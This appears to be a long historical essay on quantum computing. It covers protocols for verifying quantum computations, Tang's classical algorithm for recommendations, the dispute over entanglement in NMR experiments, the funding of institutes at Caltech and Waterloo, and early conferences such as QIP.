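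To reach 85.4 per cent, the machines essentially have to share a pair of qubits in the superposition of 00 and 11 and measure it in particular directions. Reichardt, Unger and Vazirani proved that this holds approximately for long series of games, so the customer can infer from a good score which state the machines share and how they measure it. The customer then mixes games with steps of the real computation. Neither machine can distinguish the two from its own instructions, so cheating on the computation would risk lowering the score in the games.

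The scheme makes no assumption about how powerful the machines are. It does require that quantum mechanics is correct and that the two machines cannot communicate, which is hard to guarantee during a long computation. It was also impractical, because by a later count the resources it needed grew at least as fast as the number of gates to the power 8,192. In 2017 Andrea Coladangelo and colleagues reduced the growth to slightly faster than proportional to the number of gates.

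Urmila Mahadev, then a graduate student at Berkeley, removed the need for a second machine in 2018. Her method converts the computation into a local Hamiltonian problem, so that a correct run corresponds to a low-energy state like Kitaev's. Checking that state takes only two kinds of measurement on each qubit, either directly or after a Hadamard gate. The customer can do neither, so the operator has to measure the qubits and report the results honestly, which the protocol enforces.

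1. For each qubit, the customer sends the operator a function and keeps a secret key to it. If the customer wants a direct reading, every output of the function comes from one input. For a Hadamard reading, every output comes from two inputs, one labelled 0 and the other labelled 1. Without the key, the operator can't tell the two kinds apart.
2. The operator computes the function in superposition, using the qubit as the label, and reports the output. This commits the operator to a particular state. With the second kind of function, the qubit is now entangled with two inputs, and the operator has no feasible way to learn both.
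3. The customer then chooses at random between a test and a real measurement. In a test, the operator has to return an input that gives the reported output. In a real measurement, the operator applies Hadamard gates and returns the readings, which are scrambled in a way that only the key can undo.

Mahadev's method assumes that a quantum computer cannot quickly solve "learning with errors", the problem of recovering secret numbers from many linear equations that each contain a small random error. Nobody has proved this, and if it is false, a dishonest operator could pass the tests with a wrong answer. Much of the new encryption meant to resist quantum computers relies on closely related problems. According to *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026), Reuters reported on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic was planning an announcement about the security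 of such encryption. The sources did not say whether the announcement would describe a practical weakness.

Theorists also asked how much two entangled machines with unlimited computing power could prove to an ordinary computer. In 2004 Lloyd and colleagues wrote that "we presently know almost nothing" about this. In 2020 Zhengfeng Ji, Anand Natarajan, Thomas Vidick, John Wright and Henry Yuen gave the answer, MIP* = RE. MIP* is the class of problems for which such machines can prove a "yes" answer, and RE is the class for which some finite computation, however long, can confirm one. RE includes the halting problem of deciding whether a given program ever stops, which no algorithm can solve.

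Their proof builds on the same kind of game. The customer uses it to make the machines generate their own questions and show that they did so correctly, which shortens the conversation. Repeating this trick lets the customer check ever longer computations with the same effort, without limit. An earlier result that the proof relied on turned out to contain an error, and the team replaced that step the same year. The theorem has no practical use for checking real machines, but it refuted a conjecture about infinite-dimensional matrices that the mathematician Alain Connes made in 1976.

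### Tang's algorithm

In 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum algorithm for recommending products. It starts from a large table of which customers like which products and assumes that tastes follow a few patterns. Its running time depends on the logarithm of the table's size, while every classical method known at the time took time polynomial in the size. The algorithm looked like one of the best examples of an exponential speedup for a practical problem.

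Aaronson suggested that Ewin Tang, an undergraduate at Texas, try to prove that no classical algorithm could match the quantum algorithm for making recommendations to customers. In 2018, she found one that did. The quantum algorithm needs the table of customer preferences stored in a special data structure, so that it can quickly load a customer's preferences into a superposition. Tang noticed that the same structure lets an ordinary computer pick entries at random with probability proportional to their squares, much as measuring the superposition would. A small sample chosen this way is enough to estimate the main patterns in the table and make similar recommendations.

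Tang's first classical algorithm was too slow to use and left the quantum algorithm with a polynomial advantage, but it eliminated the exponential one. Within a few years, Tang and others had done the same for several other quantum machine learning algorithms. Earlier comparisons had assumed that data was stored conveniently for the quantum computer but not for the classical algorithms. The 2004 Army call had rightly required comparison with the best classical method, but nobody had yet thought of the best method for these problems.

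Tang's approach works when a few patterns explain most of the data. It does not affect Shor's algorithm or apply to the general form of a 2009 quantum algorithm for large systems of linear equations.

### Theorems, conjectures and missing algorithms

The theorems have remained valid through every change of hardware. Theorists have proposed several designs very different from circuits, including adiabatic machines and machines that compute only by measuring a large entangled state. In their general forms, these designs can solve the same problems as circuits in polynomial time, so results about BQP apply to all of them. A 1995 proof about ion traps would have been much less useful to someone building superconducting chips in 2019.

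The field's conjectures have a more mixed record. Aaronson was right about random data, but in 2007 he and Greg Kuperberg had also asked whether a quantum computer could perform every possible operation on n qubits in polynomial time if it had the right classical oracle. Most theorists expected the answer to be no. One of OpenAI's October proofs shows that it is yes. Many researchers had also believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and when it fell, Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 per cent. (VP ≠ VNP brought it back up to 96.)

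Even the value of Shor's algorithm depends on the conjecture that factoring is hard for classical computers. In late November 2026, there were rumours that an AI company had found a much faster classical method. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) found no confirmation, and cited a cryptographer who said a forthcoming Anthropic paper did not threaten RSA. If such a method existed, Shor's theorem would still be true, but much of the original reason for funding quantum computers would be gone.

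Theorists did not produce a long list of useful quantum algorithms. Lloyd and colleagues noted that no substantially new ones appeared for more than five years after Grover's discovery. In 1999 nearly all the known exponential speedups were variations on finding a hidden period or symmetry. The two problems theorists most wanted to add were finding short vectors in lattices and deciding whether two networks are the same apart from their labels. László Babai made the big advance on the network problem in 2015, with a classical algorithm. The lattice problem has remained hard enough that cryptographers now base encryption on it.

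Lloyd and colleagues also pointed out that codebreaking will lose its value once quantum computers exist, because people will stop using the codes they can break. That leaves simulating quantum systems, Feynman's original idea, as the strongest practical case. One newer candidate is decoded quantum interferometry, a quantum algorithm that Stephen Jordan and colleagues, mostly at Google, published in 2025. It turns some optimisation problems into the problem of correcting errors in a code. On one problem, fitting a polynomial to as many constraints as possible, it was far faster than any classical method they knew of, though they had no proof that a better classical method does not exist.

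## The nuclear magnetic resonance experiments

The first machines to run the theorists' algorithms were nuclear magnetic resonance spectrometers, which chemists use to work out the structure of molecules. By the end of 1998, several groups had used them to run the Deutsch-Jozsa algorithm, Grover's search among four items and a three-qubit error-correcting code. The Boulder group, which had demonstrated the first quantum gate in 1995, had not yet run an algorithm. In 1998, however, theorists proved that none of the spectrometer experiments had produced entanglement, and physicists began to argue about whether the experiments counted as quantum computing.

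### Nuclei as qubits

Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) uses atomic nuclei that behave like tiny magnets. In a strong magnetic field, each of these nuclei has two energy states, one aligned with the field and one against it, which can serve as 0 and 1. Nuclei of different elements, or at different places in a molecule, respond to different radio frequencies, so a pulse at the right frequency rotates one nucleus without affecting the others.

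Chemical bonds also couple the nuclei, so the frequency of each depends slightly on whether its neighbour is 0 or 1. A controlled-NOT gate relies on this. One pulse tips the target nucleus onto its side. It then turns faster or slower for a few milliseconds, depending on its neighbour, so a second pulse either returns it to its starting state or flips it. Extra pulses cancel the couplings that the gate does not need.

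Nuclei in a liquid keep their superpositions for a long time. In ordinary water, these superpositions can last tens of seconds, while a pulse takes about 100 microseconds. Chemists already used sequences of hundreds of pulses, so another field had developed the equipment, as with ion traps and atomic clocks.

### Pseudo-pure states

Setting the qubits to 0 was the hard part, because at room temperature heat keeps the nuclei almost evenly divided between the two states. At a typical polarisation of 10⁻⁵, the more common state has an excess of only one nucleus in 100,000. In addition, a spectrometer can read only the combined signal of a vast number of molecules.

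David Cory, Amr Fahmy and Timothy Havel, working in Massachusetts, published a solution early in 1997, as did Gershenfeld and Chuang in *Bulk Spin-Resonance Quantum Computation*. Both groups used the fact that a spectrometer detects only imbalances. Molecules spread evenly over all the possible states produce signals that cancel, so the experimenter needs only a small surplus of molecules in one state, as long as the rest are spread evenly.

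Cory's group used magnetic field gradients to even out the background, and Gershenfeld and Chuang used some of the nuclei as labels for the others. A third method adds up several runs. For example, in a sample of four million molecules with two nuclei each and a polarisation of 10⁻⁵, pulses shuffle the populations of every state except 00 before each run.

| State | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
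| Run 1 | 1,000,020 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 999,980 |
| Run 2 | 1,000,020 | 999,980 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Run 3 | 1,000,020 | 1,000,000 | 999,980 | 1,000,000 |
| Total | 3,000,060 | 2,999,980 | 2,999,980 | 2,999,980 |

The total of 12 million molecules has a surplus of 80 in state 00. Gates leave the even background unchanged, so the summed signal matches that of a pure 00 state but is about 150,000 times weaker. Physicists call this a pseudo-pure state.

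### Factoring 15

*Experimental realization of Shor's quantum factoring algorithm using nuclear magnetic resonance*, published by Vandersypen, Steffen and colleagues in 2001, reported factoring 15 at IBM's Almaden laboratory in California with DARPA funding. The team used a custom-made iron compound in which five fluorine and two carbon nuclei served as seven qubits. Three held the exponent and four held the remainder.

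For powers of 7, the program took about 300 pulses and up to 0.72 seconds. The team ran it with 36 different preparations and added the results. In the spectrum, a qubit in state 0 gives lines pointing up, a qubit in state 1 gives lines pointing down, and an equal mixture gives lines that cancel. The last binary digit of the exponent register was 0 and the other two were mixtures, so the possible readings were 0, 2, 4 and 6. These readings are 2 apart, and dividing 8 by 2 gives the period, 4, which leads to the factors 3 and 5.

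The general form of Shor's algorithm would need eight qubits for the exponent. The team used three because 7⁴ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 15, which makes the higher digits of the exponent irrelevant. But anyone who notices this already knows that the period divides 4. The team also removed gates that had no effect on this calculation. Nobody could take such shortcuts with a number whose factors were unknown.

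The spectrometer caused another problem because it measures the average over all the molecules. This average was enough to factor 15, but factoring larger numbers would require computing the period within each molecule before the readout, which would take more qubits.

As a test of control, the experiment was more impressive. Decoherence caused most of the errors, whereas faulty control had mattered more in earlier NMR computations. The team measured how quickly each nucleus lost its state and put those figures into a simple model with no adjustable parameters, which predicted most of the distortion in the final spectra. The model also simulated the complete experiment in a few minutes on an ordinary IBM machine, so the molecule had no advantage in speed.

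### The loss of signal

For n nuclei with polarisation α, the pure fraction of the sample is roughly

ε = nα/2ⁿ

The surplus in the starting state grows only in proportion to the number of nuclei, while the number of states doubles with each nucleus. Adding a nucleus therefore cuts the signal nearly in half. Making up for a halved signal by averaging takes four times as many runs. Going from seven nuclei to 17 would weaken the signal about 400-fold and require nearly 180,000 times as many runs. With 66 nuclei, a sample of 10²³ molecules would contain a surplus of only about one molecule.

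Gershenfeld and Chuang gave this formula in their original proposal. They thought ten qubits were feasible and that going further would need better methods, such as cooling the nuclei first. They also thought trapped ions were unlikely to be practical for larger numbers of qubits. The largest liquid experiments reached about a dozen nuclei, while Quantinuum's ion machine now has 98 qubits.

In 1998 Leonard Schulman and Umesh Vazirani found a way, in principle, to avoid the exponential loss by concentrating the polarisation of many nuclei in a few. But at realistic temperatures their method would need molecules with at least a billion nuclei. Error correction would not have helped either, because a warm liquid cannot provide the fresh qubits it needs.

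Some early plans were much more ambitious. *A Desktop Bulk Spin Computer* (Harris, 2002) describes a project that Stanford, IBM, Berkeley and MIT began in August 1997. MIT was to study desktop machines and scaling to hundreds of qubits.

### The dispute over entanglement

A pseudo-pure state is almost entirely random noise. In *Separability of very noisy mixed states and implications for NMR quantum computing*, Braunstein, Caves and colleagues (1998) proved that if there is enough noise, the state has no entanglement, however entangled the pure part would be on its own.

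They wrote the state of n qubits as a weighted sum of states in which every qubit points in a definite direction. If none of the weights is negative, they can be read as probabilities. The state is then a mixture of states in which the qubits are independent, so it is not entangled.

Completely random noise has the same positive weight everywhere, which can be set to 1. For any other state, each qubit contributes a factor between −2 and 4, so the most negative weight possible comes from one factor of −2 and n − 1 factors of 4. That is −2 × 4ⁿ⁻¹, or −2²ⁿ⁻¹. If a fraction ε of the mixture is pure and the rest is noise, every weight is at least

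(1 − ε) − ε × 2²ⁿ⁻¹

This cannot be negative if ε is at most 1/(1 + 2²ⁿ⁻¹). The table compares this limit with the pure fraction that experimenters could achieve at a polarisation of 10⁻⁵.

| Qubits | Pure fraction achieved | No entanglement at or below |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻² |
| 7 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 13 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 14 | 8.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ |

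At seven qubits, the achieved fraction is about 220 times too small to allow entanglement. The magnet and temperature in the IBM experiment imply a polarisation nearer 3 × 10⁻⁵ before any losses, but even with that polarisation the fraction would be about 75 times too small.

The proof stops applying at 14 qubits, but entanglement does not necessarily begin there. Gurvits and Barnum extended the range without entanglement to 23 qubits in *Separable balls around the maximally mixed multipartite quantum states* (2003), and then to 36 in *Better bound on the exponent of the radius* (2005), far more qubits than NMR could handle.

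Braunstein and colleagues suggested that physicists should regard the experiments as "simulations of quantum computations", but stressed that they had not proved this. Even if every state in a computation is unentangled, the gates that turn one state into the next might have no classical description.

In 1999, Schack and Caves's *Classical model for bulk-ensemble NMR quantum computation* presented a classical model that replaces each nucleus with a spinning top and each gate with a set of probabilities for turning the tops. The model reproduced every three-qubit experiment done by then, including one that had reported quantum teleportation. But after a few entangling gates, it predicts a loss of signal that does not occur in a real liquid. For two qubits, the predicted signal falls by a factor of nine with each entangling gate after the fifth. Jonathan Jones and Michele Mosca had already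 run 15 entangling gates on two qubits. The model predicts that the last ten would weaken the signal by a factor of more than three billion, but the actual loss was far smaller.

Schack and Caves could not rule out a better classical model, but they suspected that any such model would eventually lose signal. They thought the power of a quantum computer might come from its entangling gates rather than from entanglement itself.

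Schack and Caves were more critical of what experimenters had written. They quoted several papers' claims to have made entangled states and called them incorrect. Supporters of NMR often said that a small fraction of the molecules really were in the entangled state. Schack and Caves replied that nothing in the preparation singled out those molecules. The same liquid could equally be described as a mixture in which every nucleus pointed in a definite direction, and no measurement could distinguish the two descriptions. Cory's group had been more careful in the abstract of *Nuclear magnetic resonance spectroscopy*, which credited NMR only with "emulating" many capabilities of quantum computers, but later in the paper they also described creating an entangled state.

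Linden and Popescu (1999), in *Good dynamics versus bad kinematics. Is entanglement needed for quantum computation?*, showed that Shor's algorithm gives no speedup on pseudo-pure states that never become entangled. They argued that the problem was the starting states, not the gates. Factoring an m-bit number takes m qubits to hold the remainders. If the state never becomes entangled, its pure fraction is at most 1/(1 + 2ᵐ), and the computer needs at least 2ᵐ runs on average. That is more than the number being factored, so trying every divisor would be faster. Linden and Popescu also showed that entanglement would not be enough, because if the pure fraction shrinks exponentially, the computer needs exponentially many runs even when the state is entangled.

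Their result left open whether other kinds of noisy state could be useful.

### One clean qubit

In *On the Power of One Bit of Quantum Information*, Knill and Laflamme (1998) had already proposed a way to use a noisy computer without making a pseudo-pure state. In their model, only one qubit starts at 0, and all the others are completely random.

1. Apply a Hadamard gate to the clean qubit.
2. Run a chosen circuit on the random qubits, but only in the part of the superposition where the clean qubit is 1.
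3. Repeat many times and measure the clean qubit's average.

Every circuit has states that it changes only by a phase. The random qubits are an equal mixture of these states, so the clean qubit picks up the average of their phases. If the circuit simulates a molecule or a magnet, the phases depend on its energies, and running the circuit for different lengths of time shows how the energy levels are distributed. Adding random qubits does not weaken the signal. Nobody knew of a fast classical method for the same task.

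The model is weaker than a full quantum computer. Knill and Laflamme proved that on black-box problems, it can need exponentially many runs to find an answer that a full quantum computer gets at once. They could not prove that the model beats a classical computer, and wrote in their acknowledgements that they "vehemently disagree" about how likely this is. Later theorists showed that a classical computer probably can't reproduce all the measurement statistics of such machines, because the polynomial hierarchy would collapse if it could.

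The one-clean-qubit model also weakened the assumption that quantum computers get their power from entanglement. In his thesis, *Quantum information theory*, Michael Nielsen noted that at high enough temperatures no two qubits in the model are ever entangled with each other, though larger groups still might be. *Quantum Computing Without Entanglement* (Biham, Brassard and colleagues, 2003) found small advantages without any entanglement. Given a fixed number of calls to the black box, a quantum computer in an almost completely random state can solve Simon's problem slightly more reliably than any classical method. *Studies on the Role of Entanglement in Mixed-state Quantum Computation* (2008) proposes discord, a broader kind of quantum correlation, as the source of the one-clean-qubit model's power. These results support the NMR groups' general point that quantum computing may not need entanglement,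 but they do not answer the objections to factoring with pseudo-pure states.

### What NMR was good for

The NMR experiments were a proxy for the quantum computer that funders wanted. They showed that long sequences of quantum gates behave as the theory predicts, and that researchers can predict the errors of a whole computation from measurements on single qubits. They could not show that a quantum computer would be fast or that anyone could build a large one. In 2001, a funder who ranked technologies only by their number of qubits might have put NMR first, even though its main weakness grew exponentially with that number.

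The field corrected its early claims quickly and in public. Braunstein and colleagues circulated their proof less than two years after the first proposals, and thanked Havel and Laflamme, who disagreed with them, for discussions at a workshop. *What Really Gives a Quantum Computer Its Power?* (Physics Today, 2000) brought the question to physicists outside the field. In their paper on factoring 15, Vandersypen and colleagues cited the critics, acknowledged that the state was never entangled and wrote that their work did not imply scalability. Laflamme, Cory and colleagues also conceded the lack of entanglement in *NMR Quantum Information Processing and Entanglement*, but maintained that the experiments were still quantum information processing. Wineland, who led the rival ion-trap group, had asked for the essay as an editor.

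Military and intelligence agencies funded both sides. The NSA funded Knill and Laflamme, and the Office of Naval Research supported Carlton Caves, who co-wrote both of the main critical papers. Caves and Cory later served on the panel for ARDA's 2004 roadmap. Although NMR had poor prospects of scaling, the panel saw "tremendous value" in what the field could learn from it.

In *Experimental Quantum Computation with Nuclear Spins in Liquid Solution*, Vandersypen (2001) correctly expected many of the techniques to be useful in hardware that scaled better. Builders of other quantum computers now routinely shape their pulses to avoid disturbing neighbouring qubits and use carefully timed flips to cancel slow noise, as NMR spectroscopists had long done. Vandersypen went on to build qubits from single electrons at Delft, and Matthias Steffen, his colleague on the factoring experiment, later led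 work on superconducting qubits at IBM.

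## Research institutes at Caltech, Waterloo and elsewhere

Vandersypen and Steffen both found lasting jobs in the field, but in the 1990s young researchers could not count on finding one. Universities hire through departments, and quantum information science fell between physics, mathematics, computer science and engineering. The researchers who advised the National Science Foundation in 1999 said that interested students did not know which department to join. Those who earned doctorates anyway found universities reluctant to hire people who did not fit the existing departments.

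These advisers expected small groups to be more productive than large centres, but they allowed for persuasive exceptions. Within a year, two of the nine members of their steering committee, the Caltech theorist John Preskill and his experimentalist colleague Jeff Kimble, had a centre.

### Caltech's postdocs

Preskill and Kimble had been holding joint group meetings called the Quantum Computing Club. In September 2000 the NSF gave them $5 million over five years to found the Institute for Quantum Information, according to the award record on Grantome. They had proposed both theory and experiments, but Preskill told Caltech that the institute began with theory only and had no space of its own until the head of the engineering division found it some.

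A million dollars a year is a small budget for a physics laboratory, but it can pay for many young theorists. Preskill told Caltech that he wanted to bring in "the best young scientists and give them a lot of freedom". They came as postdoctoral researchers for one to three years. By 2008 the institute had also paid for about 190 visitors, more than a third of them graduate students from other universities.

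By 2014, 34 former postdocs had become professors or staff scientists at national laboratories. Thirteen were in the United States, nine in Europe, six in Canada, and two each in Asia, Australia and the Middle East. Among the early postdocs, Patrick Hayden went to McGill in Montreal, Debbie Leung and Andrew Childs to Waterloo, Guifré Vidal to Queensland and Frank Verstraete to Vienna. Of the 25 people appointed between 2008 and 2014, 13 left for faculty posts and the rest were still doing quantum information research.

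That is a very good record for academic science, where most postdocs never become professors. However, Caltech could choose from the strongest applicants, many of whom would probably have done well anywhere. The institute also depended on other universities to create permanent posts and hire the people it had trained.

Experiments came a decade later, helped by a $5 million grant from the Moore Foundation (*Institute for Quantum Information and Matter*, 2010), the charity that Gordon Moore, of Moore's law, founded with his wife. Preskill says the money emboldened his group to enter an NSF competition that drew more than 50 proposals for one or two new centres. In 2011 the group won $12.6 million over five years, according to the blog post *Dial M for Matter* (2011), and Caltech later received another $13.8 million for six more years. Many of Caltech's current quantum science professors arrived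 from 2012 onwards. The grant did not pay for their posts, but Preskill thinks a visible centre helped to recruit them.

### The money at Waterloo

In Waterloo, Ontario, the private donor Mike Lazaridis supported two institutes on a much larger scale. He had made his fortune from the BlackBerry, an early smartphone, as co-head of Research in Motion. He founded the Perimeter Institute for Theoretical Physics, which is independent of any university, and then helped the University of Waterloo set up its Institute for Quantum Computing in 2002. He told the Perimeter Institute that, while building it, he had realised Canadian industry also needed a way to turn discoveries into applications.

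The main early commitments were as follows, in Canadian dollars.

| Year | Source | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Lazaridis and two colleagues | Perimeter | $120 million |
| 2004 | Mike and Ophelia Lazaridis | Quantum institute | $33.3 million |
| 2006 | Ontario | Both institutes | $50 million each |
| 2007 | Federal government | Perimeter | $50 million |
| 2008 | Mike Lazaridis | Perimeter | $50 million |
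| 2009 | Federal government | Quantum institute | $50 million |

Lazaridis's share of the first gift was $100 million, most of which was pledged but not yet paid when Research Money published *Perimeter Institute donation may pave way for golden era in Canadian philanthropy* (2000). A later gift of $25 million brought the couple's total for the quantum institute to $101 million, according to *Couple's total donations to the Institute for Quantum Computing* in Maclean's. With the $150 million for Perimeter, the couple's donations total about $250 million.

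Quantum information is one of Perimeter's nine research areas, so not all of this money went to it. In Symmetry's *Tech magnate donates another $50 million to Canada's Perimeter Institute* (2008), Lazaridis said that theory was cheap because the costs were basically "room and board, chalk, a computer system", libraries and travel.

The quantum institute had much larger costs because it also does experiments. In 2008 it began a $300 million expansion, partly funded by the federal department Industry Canada. The plan was to spend $80 million on a building, $20 million on equipment and up to $100 million on staff and programmes. Another $100 million would go into an endowment, whose returns would cover future running costs (Industry Canada, 2013). The building opened in 2012, with laboratories that control vibration, temperature and electromagnetic interference.

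Raymond Laflamme, who had helped to prove the threshold theorem at Los Alamos, was the first director of the Waterloo institute. David Cory, one of the inventors of the pseudo-pure state, joined him after 2009. Both men had led magnetic resonance experiments and went on to other work in the field.

### Posts across departments

Each professor at Waterloo's quantum institute holds a post in an ordinary department, since the university did not set up a department of quantum information. The professor's department decides on tenure and promotion, with an opinion from the institute's director. Membership of the institute comes up for renewal every five years. In 2013 the members came from six departments: physics, chemistry, computer science, electrical engineering and two in mathematics.

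Students have had a similar arrangement since 2009. They can meet the requirements of a normal department together with those of a shared quantum information programme, so a graduate's degree might be in "Computer Science (Quantum Information)" or "Chemistry (Quantum Information)". This fairly directly answers the question students were asking in 1999, since they still have to choose a department but the choice matters less.

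Figures on the quantum institute's growth come from Industry Canada and from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Evaluations of the Perimeter Institute for Theoretical Physics* (2021), which covers both institutes.

| | 2009–10 | 2013–14 | 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty | 18 | 20 | 32 |
| Postdocs | 20 | 46 | 65 |
| Graduate students | 48 | 104 | 203 |

Over the five years of the $50 million federal grant, the number of students and postdocs more than doubled, but the institute had a net gain of only two professors. About half of the grant went to the building. Leading researchers were also hard to recruit, and the institute preferred to wait for good ones. When a funder wants to create permanent posts, the first several years will probably produce mostly buildings and students.

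The Institute for Quantum Computing (2025) reported 49 postdocs in 2025, down from 65 in 2020. According to its *Annual Report* (2024), 40 of its former members are professors at universities around the world.

The number of spin-off companies rose from 3 in 2014–15 to 14 in 2019–20 and 25 in 2025. One of them, Quantum Benchmark, sold software for measuring and reducing errors in quantum computers. A recent one is developing an amplifier for the faint signals from superconducting chips, and raised $10.7 million within about six months, according to the University of Waterloo's *New Waterloo quantum startup gains fast momentum with $10.7 million in funding* (2026). The economic effects are still small. The government's evaluators cited a forecast in 2021 that Canada's quantum industry would employ about 16,000 people by 2030. The institute could link 50 new Canadian jobs to hiring by its spin-offs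 in its latest financial year.

### Oxford, Innsbruck, Singapore and Australia

Other countries created institutes without a donor like Lazaridis. Artur Ekert, whose 1994 talk in Boulder had introduced atomic physicists to quantum computing, built a Centre for Quantum Computation at Oxford later that decade. It was mostly a cluster of research groups funded by grants. Ekert left for Cambridge in 2002, and in 2007 he became the first director of the Centre for Quantum Technologies at the National University of Singapore. The Singapore government gave the centre long-term core funding and let it recruit abroad. Stephanie Wehner, another of Caltech's postdocs, moved there in 2010.

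In Austria, the publicly funded Academy of Sciences opened an institute for quantum optics and quantum information in 2003, with branches in Innsbruck and Vienna. Peter Zoller and Rainer Blatt were among its founders in Innsbruck. Blatt's group demonstrated the two-ion gate that Cirac and Zoller had proposed in 1994.

The Australian centre, based at the University of New South Wales, had a narrower focus. Much of its work followed a 1998 proposal by Bruce Kane, then at the university, to use single phosphorus atoms in silicon as qubits. The Australian Research Council began funding the centre in 2000, and the American agencies also contributed. The centre, which has had several names, has supported work on this difficult technology for more than two decades, which a series of three-year grants with strict milestones might not have done.

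### What a private donor could do

The American mission agencies paid for projects with fixed milestones and reserved their fellowships for US citizens. Lazaridis paid for buildings and an endowment, and his institutes recruited from any country. In 2019–20, 54 per cent of the quantum institute's graduate students came from abroad. At Perimeter, at least 80 per cent of doctoral students were not Canadian.

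None of this required private money, though. Singapore's government also paid for posts and foreign researchers, and the NSF gave Preskill's postdocs plenty of freedom. The more important difference seems to be between funding an institution and funding a project. Lazaridis's main advantage was that he could act early and on his own judgement. He committed $100 million to theoretical physics in 2000, six years before Ontario made its first $50 million pledge to Perimeter.

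It is harder to tell whether Lazaridis's gifts brought in the public money. In Research Money's *Ontario government commits $100 million to Waterloo Institutes*, an Ontario official said the province had decided independently of his latest donation. Each funder can also claim credit for attracting the others' contributions. Federal evaluators, for example, credited their government's $50 million with helping to attract the other $250 million for the quantum institute's expansion. Much of that money would probably have come anyway, because Lazaridis had been giving to the institute since at least 2004 and Ontario had made its pledge in 2006.

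### Dependence on one donor

Apart from Lazaridis, few private donors gave much to the quantum institute. Between 2009 and 2013 its researchers received a further $32.1 million in grants and gifts. More than half of this came from federal programmes, and only about $520,000 came from private sources.

Lazaridis's fortune was also tied to one company, Research in Motion. Its share price peaked in June 2008, the month he gave Perimeter another $50 million. By late 2012 the shares had lost more than 90 per cent of their value, and he had stepped down as co-chief executive. The institutes survived because much of the money was already in buildings or in Perimeter's endowment, and because governments were by then covering a large part of their costs. An institute that relied on a yearly donation from him would have been in serious trouble.

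Perimeter's funding is less secure than a university institute's would be. Most federal research grants in Canada go to universities, so Perimeter's professors can apply only through a university post. The main grant open to them cannot pay for postdocs, who made up 60 per cent of Perimeter's resident researchers in 2019–20, so Perimeter has to find that money itself.

Government funding can also end, as Ontario's operating support for Waterloo's quantum institute did in 2018–19. After 2014, the institute's main federal grant, worth about $5 million a year, was renewed for only two or three years at a time, which made it poorly suited to supporting professors who may stay for thirty years.

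Concentrating so much in one town had benefits. Half the quantum institute's faculty said access to Perimeter had helped persuade them to come, and over about five years the institute's members gave 13 per cent of the talks at the field's main theory conference. But members worked mostly with colleagues at the university and Perimeter, and had little contact with other Canadian quantum institutes. In 2015 and 2016 the federal government awarded $176.3 million in large quantum grants to universities in British Columbia and Quebec and to Waterloo, which got $76.3 million.

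### Whether the institutes made the difference

The Canadian government evaluated the two institutes in 2013, 2017 and 2021, and reached very favourable conclusions each time. None of the evaluations had a comparison group of similar researchers without such an institute.

KPMG interviewed seven people for Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Evaluation of the Perimeter Institute for Theoretical Physics* (2017). Five were Perimeter managers or board members, and two worked in the government branch that ran the grant. KPMG decided that no other institute was fully comparable to Perimeter, and compared only administrative costs. For results, it relied on its own evaluation from the year before. It had interviewed eight of the nine members of Perimeter's scientific advisory committee for that earlier evaluation, according to Research Money's *Perimeter Institute's research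 and social impacts get glowing review in KPMG report*.

In 2013, the quantum institute's evaluators consulted outside scientists, including some at MIT and Caltech, who thought highly of it. The evaluators did not formally analyze its publications. In 2021, the government compared the two institutes with others, but only on their research areas, activities, funding and governance.

The 2021 evaluation contains one estimate of what would have happened without Perimeter. In 2019 Canada ranked first in physics and space science by the share of its papers that were among the most cited 1 per cent, and without Perimeter's papers it would have ranked fourth. This assumes that none of Perimeter's researchers would have written highly cited papers elsewhere in Canada, and that the money would have produced nothing if spent another way. The estimate also covers all of physics, so it provides little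 evidence about Perimeter's effect on quantum information.

The evaluators could have run a better test by comparing the later careers of the postdocs the quantum institute hired with those of the strongest candidates it turned down, but they did not. In the years before 2013, the institute received 87 to 119 applications a year for postdoctoral posts and accepted 5 to 18.

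## Lecture notes, textbooks, schools and conferences

In the interview *John Preskill* (Zierler, 2021), Preskill recalls putting computer scientists in the same offices as physicists at Caltech so that they would talk to each other. The two groups had learned different mathematics and published in different places, and in the 1990s few universities taught quantum computing.

In the late 1980s, Shor heard Charles Bennett of IBM describe a way to send secret keys using quantum states. Bennett and Gilles Brassard had published the scheme in 1984, but nobody had proved it secure. Shor thought about a proof for a while but gave up because he could not see how to turn quantum mechanics into precise enough mathematics. In 2000 he and Preskill found a simple proof. Two earlier proofs were complicated, but Shor noticed that one of them implicitly used CSS codes, the error-correcting codes he had helped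 discover. By then both Shor, a mathematician, and Preskill, a former particle physicist, could work with those codes.

### Turin, Aarhus and the summer schools

The first regular workshops took place at the Villa Gualino in Turin. In *What is actually teleported?*, Peres describes the participants in June 1993 as "a small number of addicts". His group photograph shows 24 people, including Bennett, Deutsch, Ekert, Vazirani and Ben Schumacher, who coined the word "qubit". Ten years later all but one of them still worked in the field. The workshop grew every year until it outgrew the villa, and the organisers then ended the series.

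It could be hard to interest people outside this group in the subject. In 1990 Peres and William Wootters submitted a paper on whether measuring two identical quantum systems together reveals more than measuring them separately. The typical referee thought the paper might be correct but asked why it was interesting, and one of Peres's colleagues told him it was "only engineering". The same question led to quantum teleportation, a way to transfer an unknown quantum state using an entangled pair and two ordinary bits. Its six inventors wrote the teleportation paper by e-mail from five places in four countries.

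Most early meetings leaned towards physics. In January 1998, BRICS, a computer science centre at the University of Aarhus in Denmark, held one for the computer science side of the field. The organisers welcomed topics related to physics but excluded specific hardware designs. They scheduled six talks a day and left time for participants to work together.

The Aarhus meeting became the annual Quantum Information Processing conference (QIP). Under its charter, QIP publishes no proceedings, and speakers can present work that has already appeared elsewhere. Computer scientists, who publish mainly in conference proceedings, and physicists, who publish mainly in journals, could therefore both present at QIP without giving up their usual outlets.

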